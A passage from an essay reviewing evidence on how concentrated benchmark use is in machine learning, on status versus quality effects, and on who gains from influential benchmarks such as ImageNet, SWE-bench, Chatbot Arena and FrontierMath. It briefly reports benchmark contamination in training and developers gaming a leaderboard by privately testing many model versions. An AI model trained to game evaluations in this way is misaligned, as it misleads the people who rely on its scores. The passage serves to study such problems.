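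Cebrian and colleagues' best estimate is that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year, but the margin of error includes no change. They conclude that concentration has been broadly stable, which is more than the data can support. The data are also compatible with a large decline, since a fall of 14% a year would remove over a third of the concentration in three years.

### After ImageNet

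More recent counts show that the leading benchmarks have changed. For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the datasets in more than 100,000 papers published at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. Use of MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, rose sharply from 2023.

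The number of papers in their collection grew by half between 2022 and 2024, so ImageNet's share fell faster than its count. The data for 2025 covers only part of the year, so any drop that year is uninformative. Papers presenting benchmarks grew from 10.07% of the total in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025. Because new benchmarks start with few users, this growth could raise the Gini coefficient even if the most-used benchmarks were losing share.

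The new leaders may not last as long as ImageNet did. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the best models scored too closely to be told apart. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and companies have already stopped reporting scores on some of them. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no score for MMLU or for MATH-500, a smaller version of MATH, and leading developers now prefer harder tests. A company may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering result.

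Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Developers use a variety of benchmarks, but nearly every report could still include the same small core.

The largest recent collection of results, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), also has a long tail. It contains scores for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from papers, leaderboards and test logs. The 25 most common benchmarks, about 1% of the total, account for barely a quarter of the results, which is still a very unequal distribution. By contrast, five companies made 23 of the 24 most often evaluated models. The collection depends on what volunteers contributed and which results were easy to obtain, and a single leaderboard with hundreds of models can add hundreds of results for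 one benchmark. Its figures are therefore not comparable with counts of papers.

Research on geospatial foundation models has hardly converged on shared benchmarks. These models learn from satellite and other Earth-observation data and are meant for reuse in many tasks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on them from 2019 to 2025. The papers used 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of the evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the top ten. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of benchmarks appearing in just one paper grew from 13 to 98.

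The Gini for these papers is 0.51 and has been stable since 2023. That is not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for the median task. But in the ten-dataset example with a Gini of 0.60, the top three datasets had 72% of the usages, whereas here no benchmark is popular enough to serve as a common standard. The Gini is still moderate because the popular benchmarks are used somewhat more than the hundreds of others. Corley and colleagues regard the lack of a shared core as a serious problem because nobody can tell which model is best, as defenders of concentration would predict.

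By contrast, *LAND* (2026) found a relatively high Gini coefficient for citations between papers on datasets for neuromorphic sensors, which work somewhat like the nervous system. But most of those papers cited only one other dataset, and people who make datasets may cite them differently from people who use them.

### Level and trend

Dataset use is very unequal in almost every corpus that researchers have examined, which is strong evidence for the weakest of the three claims about a Matthew effect. A single task often has one or two favourites, but no reliable count shows one dataset or institution controlling the whole field. The only figure that comes close is the 31% share in the study of language-model benchmarks, which is inconsistent with that study's own HHI. Satellite research shows that a field may not even have a common standard.

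Whether concentration is rising is much less certain. There is good evidence that the Gini coefficient rose between 2015 and 2020 in most areas outside language, but not that the most popular datasets took a growing share. No comparable series covers the years after 2020, so any claim that concentration is increasing today relies on six-year-old data. The study of language-model benchmarks can't show whether concentration held steady or fell, and the Gini for satellite research has stopped rising.

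ImageNet's falling share of use shows that a leading position may not last. In the simplest model of preferential attachment, a dataset with thousands of users keeps roughly the same share from then on, but the model leaves out changes in what researchers want to study. Many moved from images to language, where ImageNet's popularity was of little help. A count across the whole field can't show whether ImageNet's share also fell among researchers who still classify images. It could have kept its share among them while their part of the field shrank.

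## Whether status or quality decides which benchmarks win

Researchers who care only about quality can concentrate on a few datasets just as strongly as researchers who follow prestige. Suppose ten datasets for one task have quality scores from 80 down to 71, one point apart, and every researcher judges quality perfectly and picks the best. The top dataset gets all the use, although the second is only one point worse, and the Gini coefficient, corrected for the small number of datasets, is 1. This happens even if no researcher knows who made the datasets. If strong research groups also tend to make better datasets, most of the winners will come from famous institutions as well.

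To measure a status effect, one has to know how the same dataset would have done under a different name. Let U(q, s) be the number of papers that use a dataset of quality q whose makers have status s. The gap between a famous laboratory's dataset of quality q₁ and an obscure laboratory's dataset of quality q₀ is then

U(q₁, famous) − U(q₀, obscure) = [U(q₁, famous) − U(q₀, famous)] + [U(q₀, famous) − U(q₀, obscure)]

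The first bracket is the part of the gap due to quality, and the second is the part due to status. Suppose 500 papers use the famous laboratory's dataset and 100 use the obscure laboratory's. If 150 papers would have used the obscure laboratory's dataset under the famous name, status explains 50 of the 400-paper gap. If 450 would have used it, status explains 350. The usage counts are the same in both cases and nobody observes U(q₀, famous), so we can't tell from the counts how much of the gap is due to status.

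Researchers can separate the effects of status from those of quality by showing people the same work under different names, or by finding an event that raises someone's status without changing the work. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* describes a common approach, which is to compare prizewinners with researchers of similar ability who did not win. This works only if the two groups were similar before the prize. Most of the good tests come from outside machine learning.

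### Popular songs by unknown bands

An experiment with pop songs shows how much popularity can matter when none of the bands has any status. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 14,341 people free downloads of 48 songs. Most of the participants came from a website for teenagers. Neither a student-radio DJ nor the website's music editor recognised any of the bands.

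A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then, for people who saw the counts, with the most popular songs at the top.

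This design provides a comparison that usage counts alone don't. The choices of people who couldn't see the counts measure how appealing each song is, and the eight worlds show what happens when the same songs compete repeatedly from the same starting point.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and most unequal when the website listed the most popular songs first. The winners also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The typical participant listened to only one song, so the download counts probably mattered mainly as a guide to what was worth hearing.

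In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, 12,207 participants saw download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises a trial with more than 100,000 comments on a discussion website, some of which researchers gave a random first vote. A positive first vote attracted further positive votes, while comments given a negative one drew more votes of both kinds and ended up no worse off than comments the researchers had left alone.

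These experiments are strong evidence that early success can produce later success without any difference in quality. They do not test the Matthew effect in Merton's strict sense, because none of the bands was famous. It is also unclear how well the results apply to benchmarks. A researcher may spend months working with a dataset, and so has more reason to check its quality than a teenager with a free song. But the researcher also has a stronger reason to choose what others use, because researchers need comparable scores.

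### Prizes, grants and later success

Azoulay and colleagues held quality constant by studying papers that biomedical scientists had published before becoming investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American appointment that brings generous funding. They compared these papers, which the new money could not have improved, with closely matched papers by other scientists.

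The appointment led to more citations of the old papers, but in the version published in 2014 the researchers describe the increase as small and short-lived. It was larger for papers whose quality was harder to judge and for scientists who had relatively low status before the appointment. If people treat benchmarks the same way, a famous name should matter most for a new dataset that few people have examined, and less for ImageNet, which thousands of researchers have used and criticised.

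Grants appear to have a larger effect than this. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that had awarded €2.4 billion since 2000. Reviewers ranked recent PhDs who applied for an early-career grant of €250,000, and everyone above a cut-off received one. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. The researchers then followed both groups through later competitions.

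| Later outcome | Just above the cut-off | Just below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won that grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original award. No other pair of neighbouring ranks showed a significant gap. The winners' advantage is hard to explain by ability, because the line between the two groups was almost arbitrary. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that some people defend the Matthew effect as a fair reward for better researchers, but that defence is weak in this case.

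The narrow losers fell behind partly because they were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Among those who applied, about 44% of the narrow winners (26/59) and 25% of the narrow losers (10/40) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% would have won a grant. By this rough calculation, their lower application rate accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. The true figure could be different because the losers who applied again may not have been typical.

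The rest of the gap could be a status effect, with later reviewers impressed by the earlier award itself. They do not seem to have been rewarding extra research it paid for, because winning the first grant did not produce a jump in publications or citations. But the winners also had more time and money to prepare a good proposal, and Bol and colleagues could not rule out that those proposals were better.

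Recognition can also make people work harder. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave awards to randomly chosen editors among the most productive 1% on Wikipedia. The awards raised the editors' productivity by 60% and made them six times as likely to receive further awards from other people. Some of those further awards presumably recognised the extra work. Likewise, the makers of a popular benchmark may succeed again because their first success encouraged them to work harder on the next one.

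The two studies of scientists suggest that status does more for people than for their existing papers. Winning a grant greatly improved the chance of winning another, while citations of earlier papers rose only slightly after a prestigious appointment. If benchmarks follow the same pattern, a famous name adds little to a benchmark's popularity, but a popular benchmark helps its makers win funding for the next one. However, neither study covered datasets, and even a small effect of a famous name on each user's choice could grow if later users copy earlier ones.

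### Reviewers and citations in computing

Peer review provides a more direct test, because different reviewers can read the same paper with and without its authors' names. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes such a test at a conference on web search and data mining, where two of each paper's four reviewers knew who had written it and two did not.

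Seeing who wrote a paper multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend accepting it by 1.63 if it had a famous author, 1.58 if it came from a top university and 2.10 if it came from a top company. A paper from a top company with a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who doesn't know its origin would have about a 41% chance from one who does. This is a substantial status effect, but the comparison isn't perfect, because reviewers could express a preference for certain papers, and those who saw names were keener to review papers from top institutions.

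ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2022) compared scores before and after the change. Papers by the most prestigious authors received lower scores once reviewers could no longer see the names, but the change had little effect on which papers the conference accepted, because many of these papers were good enough to get in anyway. Other changes at the conference may also have affected the results.

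Blind review cannot remove any effect of status on which benchmarks researchers choose, because a researcher who downloads a dataset normally knows who made it, even if the reviewers of the original paper did not.

Citations are closer to that choice, since they come after publication, when everyone can see the names. Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, studied 17,942 papers published between 2005 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. They mapped which authors had written papers together and calculated how central each author was. One of their measures, closeness, is

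closeness(i) = (N − 1) / Σ d(i, j)

where N is the number of authors and d(i, j) is the number of steps between authors i and j through their co-authors. In a network of five people, someone who has written with all four others has a closeness of 4/4 = 1. Someone at the end of a chain is 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps from the others and has a closeness of 4/10 = 0.4.

Papers by well-connected authors received more citations. The correlation between closeness and a paper's citation rank among papers from the same year was about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But well-connected authors might also choose more popular topics or write better papers. To account for content, Jie and colleagues trained a language model to predict a paper's citation rank from information including its title and abstract.

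For papers from 2015 to 2020, the language model's prediction from the title and abstract, together with basic facts such as the conference and number of authors, explained 60.5% of the variation in citation rank. Adding the authors' connections raised this only to about 60.9%. The model was trained on the citation ranks of many of these papers, so its predictions may already have included some of the authors' influence. But a title and abstract do not show whether the experiments were sound. If well-connected authors do more careful work, some of the increase from adding connections comes from quality.

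A paper also did slightly better when one of its authors was at least 50% more central than the first author. The difference was a few percentile points for a paper in the middle of the ranking. Jie and colleagues suspect that some of these co-authors contribute little more than their names, but the data do not show who did the work, and an experienced co-author might instead have improved the paper.

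### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering the question for benchmarks. It covers tests of three weaknesses in language models: prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that misleads the model; jailbreaks, which get round its safeguards; and hallucination, in which it makes things up. The researchers searched for every benchmark on these problems published between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and November 2024, and found 31.

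They measured adoption mainly by how many citations a benchmark received per day, excluding citations by its own authors. Citations are only a rough guide to usage. To measure prominence, they used the highest h-index among the benchmark's authors. A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.

Benchmarks with more prominent authors tended to receive more citations. The rank correlation between authors' h-index and citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that both measures put the benchmarks in the same order. With only 31 benchmarks, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.85, so the correlation is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. The benchmarks' own success cannot explain much of the correlation, because one popular paper can raise an author's h-index by at most one.

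Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks with and without an author from industry (p = 0.834). University rankings also had almost no relationship with citations in a regression that included several other factors. On a common scale, the coefficients for two university rankings were −0.02 and −0.03, compared with 0.98 for the top author's h-index.

This fits poorly with Koch and colleagues' argument, which is about elite institutions rather than well-known individuals. But the regression has eight factors and only 31 benchmarks, so its results are unstable. In those results, an author's total citations even have a large negative effect on a benchmark's citations, probably because total citations and the h-index overlap so much. Because the regression controls for authors' prominence, it could also hide any advantage that institutions gain by hiring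 prominent people.

But most of the 42 researchers who answered a survey by Chu and colleagues thought that both the authors' prominence and their institution affect how influential a benchmark becomes. Four said, without being asked, that a blog post from a large company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can make a big difference. These are opinions from a small group, but they raise the possibility that a company could make a benchmark popular by writing about it, even if the company didn't help create it. This effect would be easy to miss in the regression.

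Chu and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks' code worked. Two doctoral researchers spent more than 220 hours between them trying to run it, with a limit of four hours for setting up and debugging each benchmark. The code ran without modification for only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%). Another nine worked after repairs, three did not work at all, and seven had no code available. The usual problems were incompatible software versions and references to files that didn't exist.

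Benchmarks with code that could be made to run had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The same was true of benchmarks whose code ran without modification (p = 0.005), but not of those whose code needed repairs. A direct comparison between these last two groups was inconclusive, so the results do not establish that users reward code that works first time.

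Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between adoption and code quality, which they measured with automatic tools that check for errors, poor style and unnecessary complexity. Prominent authors didn't write significantly better code either. However, 20 of the 42 survey respondents said better code made them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it made no difference.

These results measure the quality of a benchmark's code, not how well it tests a model, so they do not show that status beats quality. A benchmark with untidy code can still expose a serious weakness in a language model. Prominent researchers may have a better sense of which problems matter, or write questions that separate safe models from unsafe ones more reliably. Chu and colleagues could not measure this. They say that the correlation could come from a Matthew effect, from better work by prominent authors,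 or from both.

A stronger study could use Azoulay and colleagues' method to compare datasets whose makers later won a major prize or moved to a famous laboratory with similar datasets whose makers did not. Because the datasets themselves would not change, a sudden rise in their use after the prize or move would be good evidence of a status effect. Researchers could also describe new datasets to colleagues, switch the makers' names at random, and ask which datasets the colleagues would use. Either study would need to check whether the makers had also improved a dataset's software or advertised it more widely.

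### When AI systems do the reading

People now use language models to search the literature, review papers and choose what to cite. Two experiments suggest that these systems can make more concentrated choices than people do, even though models lack motives that might sway a person towards elite institutions, such as envy of a rival or hope for a job at a famous university.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to compare papers from machine-learning conferences two at a time and choose the better one. They then gave every paper a score β so that the scores fitted the model's choices as closely as possible. The formula for the chance that paper i beats paper j was

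P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The researchers made three million comparisons between papers for each of two years of ICLR, at a cost of about $1,350 a year, and ranked the papers by score. Two papers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a paper whose score is one point higher wins about 73% of the time.

In 2023, ten institutions supplied first authors for 43.8% of the papers in the model's top tier, compared with 27.0% in the human reviewers' top tier. In 2024 the figures were 37.2% and 26.7%. The top tiers contained only 89 papers in 2023 and 86 in 2024, so these percentages are imprecise, and the differences amount to about fifteen papers and nine papers. Still, the model's choices were more concentrated than the human ones at every conference that Zhang and colleagues compared.

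Prestige may not explain the model's choices. Its instructions had no field for authors' names, though the main text could have contained other clues, such as references to the authors' earlier work. The model also favoured different subjects than people did. For ICLR 2024, it accepted 56% of the robotics papers, compared with 32% accepted by people, and 12% of the learning theory papers, compared with 50%. The papers it favoured resembled other submissions more closely than those favoured by human reviewers. If a few large laboratories produce much of the applied work on popular topics, a model that favours such work will also favour those laboratories, even without information about who wrote the papers.

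It is also unclear whether the model chose badly. The ICLR 2024 papers it would have accepted had received an average of 20.0 citations, slightly more than the 19.4 for the papers that people accepted. But citations partly reflect the authors' reputation, and the papers that people accepted also had the advantage of appearing at the conference.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the signs of status more thoroughly. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, randomized the years, and hid the citation counts and publication venues. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw thirty of the papers,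 drawn at random, and could cite at most ten.

The twelve most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers received no citations, although each had appeared in about thirty of the lists. Random choice would have left almost none uncited. The citations were much less concentrated than real benchmark use, but this concentration arose in a single round, with no popularity counts to influence the models' choices.

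The models' preferences were also similar. A single shared ranking accounted for 68–73% of the variation, and preferences were almost as similar across companies as within them. A writer therefore cannot solve the problem by consulting several models, since even the best mixture of the eleven kept 55% of the extra concentration.

Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were about as concentrated as random ones. The twelve papers they chose most often received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice from the same 53 lists. This comparison is limited because one expert completed 41 of the lists. The experts were also only choosing papers, whereas the models were writing text. Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by asking the models for only a list of citations, and the models' choices remained concentrated.

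Hiding the names may not have removed every trace of reputation. The papers were real and had between 50 and 500 citations each, so the models' training data could have included them and other people's praise of them. Tests with reworded papers suggest that content explains about 90% of the variation in one model's preferences, but a model might recognise a well-known method even when it is paraphrased. The researchers leave open whether the models had learned the field's existing opinions or shared an idea of what a good paper looks like.

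In either case, the models concentrated their citations without seeing who was famous or popular. This makes usage counts even harder to interpret as AI systems take on more research. Neither experiment asked the models to choose a benchmark, but if they have similarly fixed preferences among datasets, the leading benchmarks could attract more use even if no person or model favoured famous names. In trial runs without the citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the thirty papers and showed no detectable favouritism. A researcher who can test a new method on only three or four benchmarks faces a much tighter limit.

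## Who makes the influential benchmarks and what it gains them

The makers of a successful benchmark may gain prestige, which brings citations, jobs and money for the next project. They may also steer research, because whoever runs a benchmark chooses its tasks and scoring rules and, as Cebrian and colleagues note, decides what counts as a failure. Prestige and influence don't always go together. A company that pays for a test may influence research without getting any credit, and a professor may become famous for a dataset that only speeds up work people were already doing.

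### The most connected institutions

Cebrian and colleagues mapped a network of language-model benchmarks, their authors and the authors' institutions. Google had the most links of any institution, about 420, followed by Microsoft (about 150), Stanford (125), Carnegie Mellon (96) and Berkeley (89). OpenAI was tenth, with 36.

This ranking mostly reflects how many people worked on benchmarks. HumanEval, OpenAI's programming test, has about 58 authors and about 58 links. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Google coordinated, has about 450 authors and about 450 links, more than six times as many links as any other benchmark. If the language model that guessed authors' employers placed a large share of the BIG-bench authors at Google, this one benchmark could explain much of Google's lead.

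MMLU, the set of college-level questions, falls outside the network's top ten benchmarks because it had only seven authors. Yet six of the seven are among the ten most connected individuals, which means they also worked on other benchmarks, before or after MMLU. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, later led the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that made the very difficult test Humanity's Last Exam with the data company Scale AI. This pattern could mean that one successful benchmark helps its makers with the next, or simply that the team is good at making benchmarks. It also suggests that the advantage belongs to people, who can take it with them when they change employer.

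### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2006 as a new professor at Illinois, according to the University of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). She moved to Princeton in 2007 and later to Stanford. At Princeton, she had limited resources and few supporters apart from Kai Li, an unrelated senior computer scientist, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*.

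She also had trouble finding money. Li recalled winning none of the federal grants she applied for, and that one reviewer thought it shameful for Princeton to research such a topic. Her team started by paying undergraduates to collect pictures, which was far too slow. If a student needed ten seconds to check each picture, checking 30 million once would take about 83,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work. A graduate student then told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each, and the project became affordable.

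The plan for organising the pictures also came from a colleague, Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent twenty years helping to build WordNet, a database of more than 145,000 English words grouped by meaning. Princeton University reports that Li chose the name ImageNet after learning about WordNet. The 2009 paper, *ImageNet*, presented 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 of WordNet's categories and aimed for tens of millions of pictures.

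ImageNet impressed few people at first. Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* quotes the journalist Dave Gershgorn, who wrote that a leading computer-vision conference gave the ImageNet paper a poster instead of a talk. Li's team handed out ImageNet pens to attract interest. Many researchers doubted that more data would lead to better algorithms, and they changed their minds only after AlexNet's victory in 2012.

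At Princeton, Li met an expert on word meanings, a senior ally and a student who happened to know about Mechanical Turk. A researcher at a small college would have been much less likely to meet all three. Merton would have recognised this as cumulative advantage, since working at a rich institution made it easier to produce something good. This history doesn't fit a simple status effect, in which a famous university's name attracts the first users, because Li did not get a grant or a talk through Princeton's name.

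The rewards came later and were very large. Li went on to direct Stanford's AI laboratory and to serve as chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business. She might have had a distinguished career anyway, but she is best known for ImageNet. Illinois and Princeton still publicise their part in it, years after she left. The prestige from ImageNet has therefore spread to at least three universities, which would not show up in a count that credits each dataset to a single institution.

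ImageNet also steered research. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, attribute much of the progress in recognising objects to researchers' pursuit of "north stars", critical problems that guide a field. Li, whose team built ImageNet, has a stake in this account, but it is plausible because thousands of people took up a problem and a style of research that many experts had doubted. However, her team did not choose the neural networks that won, and the experiments with ImageNot suggest that many of the team's detailed choices made little difference to which methods succeeded.

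ImageNet inherited its categories from WordNet, including categories for kinds of people, some of which had offensive labels. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) note that earlier researchers had found the people categories highly problematic and that ImageNet's makers have since updated them. Anyone who had trained a model on the full original collection had also adopted its makers' way of classifying people, probably without much thought.

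### SWE-bench

Researchers at Princeton released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives a language model a real problem reported in an open-source program. The model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The 2,294 original tasks came from twelve Python projects.

Companies adopted SWE-bench quickly, probably because it tests the ability to fix software, which is close to what they wanted to sell. When the start-up Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in 2024, it advertised a SWE-bench score of just under 14%. Princeton's name may have helped a little, but a company with a coding product needed a believable score, and few other tests provided one.

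In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the original researchers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked. Developers of language models soon treated this version as the standard. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. According to a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI did so because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

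Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers pick training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench's tasks, which is less direct than memorising the answers but can raise scores in much the same way. If so, the benchmark is steering effort into one style of task in one programming language, which is rather wasteful.

The Princeton researchers gained prestige from creating a widely known benchmark. But much of the control over it passed to OpenAI, which produced the version that most companies reported scores on and then declared that version out of date. OpenAI could not force anyone else to stop using it, but its rivals had little reason to keep advertising scores on a test that a leading developer had publicly called unreliable.

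Companies that sell coding tools are now making the replacement benchmarks. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades a code change by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. This is stricter than checking whether the tests pass, because maintainers may reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the program. The following month Anthropic published a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison, so at least one leading developer considers the benchmark worth reporting.

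FrontierCode may well be a better measure than SWE-bench. It also gives Cognition some influence over what counts as good programming in the market where it sells Devin. A university group has less to gain from a particular definition of good programming, though it may lack the money to keep writing new tasks.

### Chatbot Arena

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators use the votes to rank the models, so they do not need to write questions or correct answers themselves. The site became a common reference point within months.

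In 2025 the founders turned the project into a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Investors valued it at $600 million that May and at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It sells evaluations to companies, including developers whose models appear in its public ranking. No other academic benchmark in this section has led so directly to so much money. The valuation reflects the site's millions of votes and the sales investors hope for, as well as its prestige.

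The best-known criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, which covers about two million comparisons between models. It reports that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer can use this data to train models that appeal to the site's voters. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which also competes in the ranking.

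Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. On average, the luckiest version will score about 20 points above its true level. If the company could keep that score, it would climb the ranking without improving anything.

Arena's operators replied that any developer may submit as many models as it likes, and that nobody is treated unfairly because a rival chose to submit more. They also objected, reasonably, to a simulation in the paper that assumed a company's versions were all equally good. If the versions really differ, private testing helps the company find and release a better one, at least by the standards of the site's voters. New votes after the release would also remove most of the luck from its score. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a large company can afford to build 27 versions and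 a small laboratory may have only one to submit.

Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4, but the version it released ranked much lower. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Arena then tightened its rules. Arena's operators can therefore decide what companies may publish about their scores, which gives them considerable power over how companies present new models.

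The site may also steer research, but this is harder to establish. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, the speaker repeated AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's concern that teams may be building models that do better on Arena instead of better models overall. Voters seem to like bullet points, nested lists and emojis, which developers can easily add. The speaker also argued that people rely on the ranking because they recognise it and lack the time to study its methods. Koch and colleagues suggested a similar process for ImageNet, but Arena's audience also includes the general public.

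### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch's announcement in November 2024 included comments from winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that nobody had told the mathematicians about this support. According to the post, most of them believed that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

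Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems after Epoch had approached several possible funders. OpenAI owns all the problems. It has the problems and solutions for 250, and gets only the problems for the other 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

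Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received an answer only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch admitted it should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to disclose such agreements publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* argued that the funding of such an important test should have been public from the beginning, even though the secrecy did not by itself make the benchmark worse.

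Branford and Kraft go further and say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They point out that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke it, but a developer that has the solutions can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was accurate. But The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 reserved problems, which were not ready yet.

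Those 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance will typically move its score on 50 problems by about 6 percentage points. Its score on the other 250 will also vary a little, so a gap of up to 13 points between the two sets could easily be luck. OpenAI also has the text of the reserved problems and could pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

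In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's public release of o3 and measured about 10%. That version differed from the December one, which had used more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that access to the solutions had helped, though it shows why people want someone other than the developer to run the test.

FrontierMath brought Epoch money, much attention and a further commission from OpenAI for even harder problems. Epoch also lost some trust because of it. OpenAI got an impressive result for its launch. The case is mixed evidence about prestige, because the mathematicians' reputations made the benchmark more credible, but it came from a small research group, not an elite university. It is better evidence that a funder can control who sees a benchmark and when the public learns about it. Nothing in the published terms suggests that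 OpenAI chose the mathematics.

### Paying for face recognition

Governments and companies also pay for benchmarks in areas where they expect to use the results. Koch and colleagues examined who funded eight leading face-recognition datasets. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of them, which accounted for 33.69% of dataset usages in the face-recognition research community.

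MS-Celeb-1M was a collection of about ten million photographs of nearly 100,000 people that Microsoft gathered from the internet. Many of those people did not know they were in it. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, but it could not stop researchers who had already downloaded it from using and sharing their copies.

These figures show that organisations interested in surveillance or commercial uses paid for a substantial part of the field's shared data. They fit better with the view that funders steer research than with the view that prestige does. But a funder may support a problem that researchers already find interesting, and Koch and colleagues give no comparable figures for a task with less obvious military or commercial value, such as recognising birds. Also, two thirds of the usages were of datasets with at least some other source of funding.

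### What AI companies report

If academic prestige decided which benchmarks count, one would expect leading AI companies to report many of those that leading conferences honour. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder than the Task*, provide a way to check. They assembled 522 prominent benchmarks from three groups:

- 106 that appear in two public indices, from the companies and research groups Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI
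- 321 whose papers won an award or a prominent presentation at one of six leading conferences between 2023 and 2026
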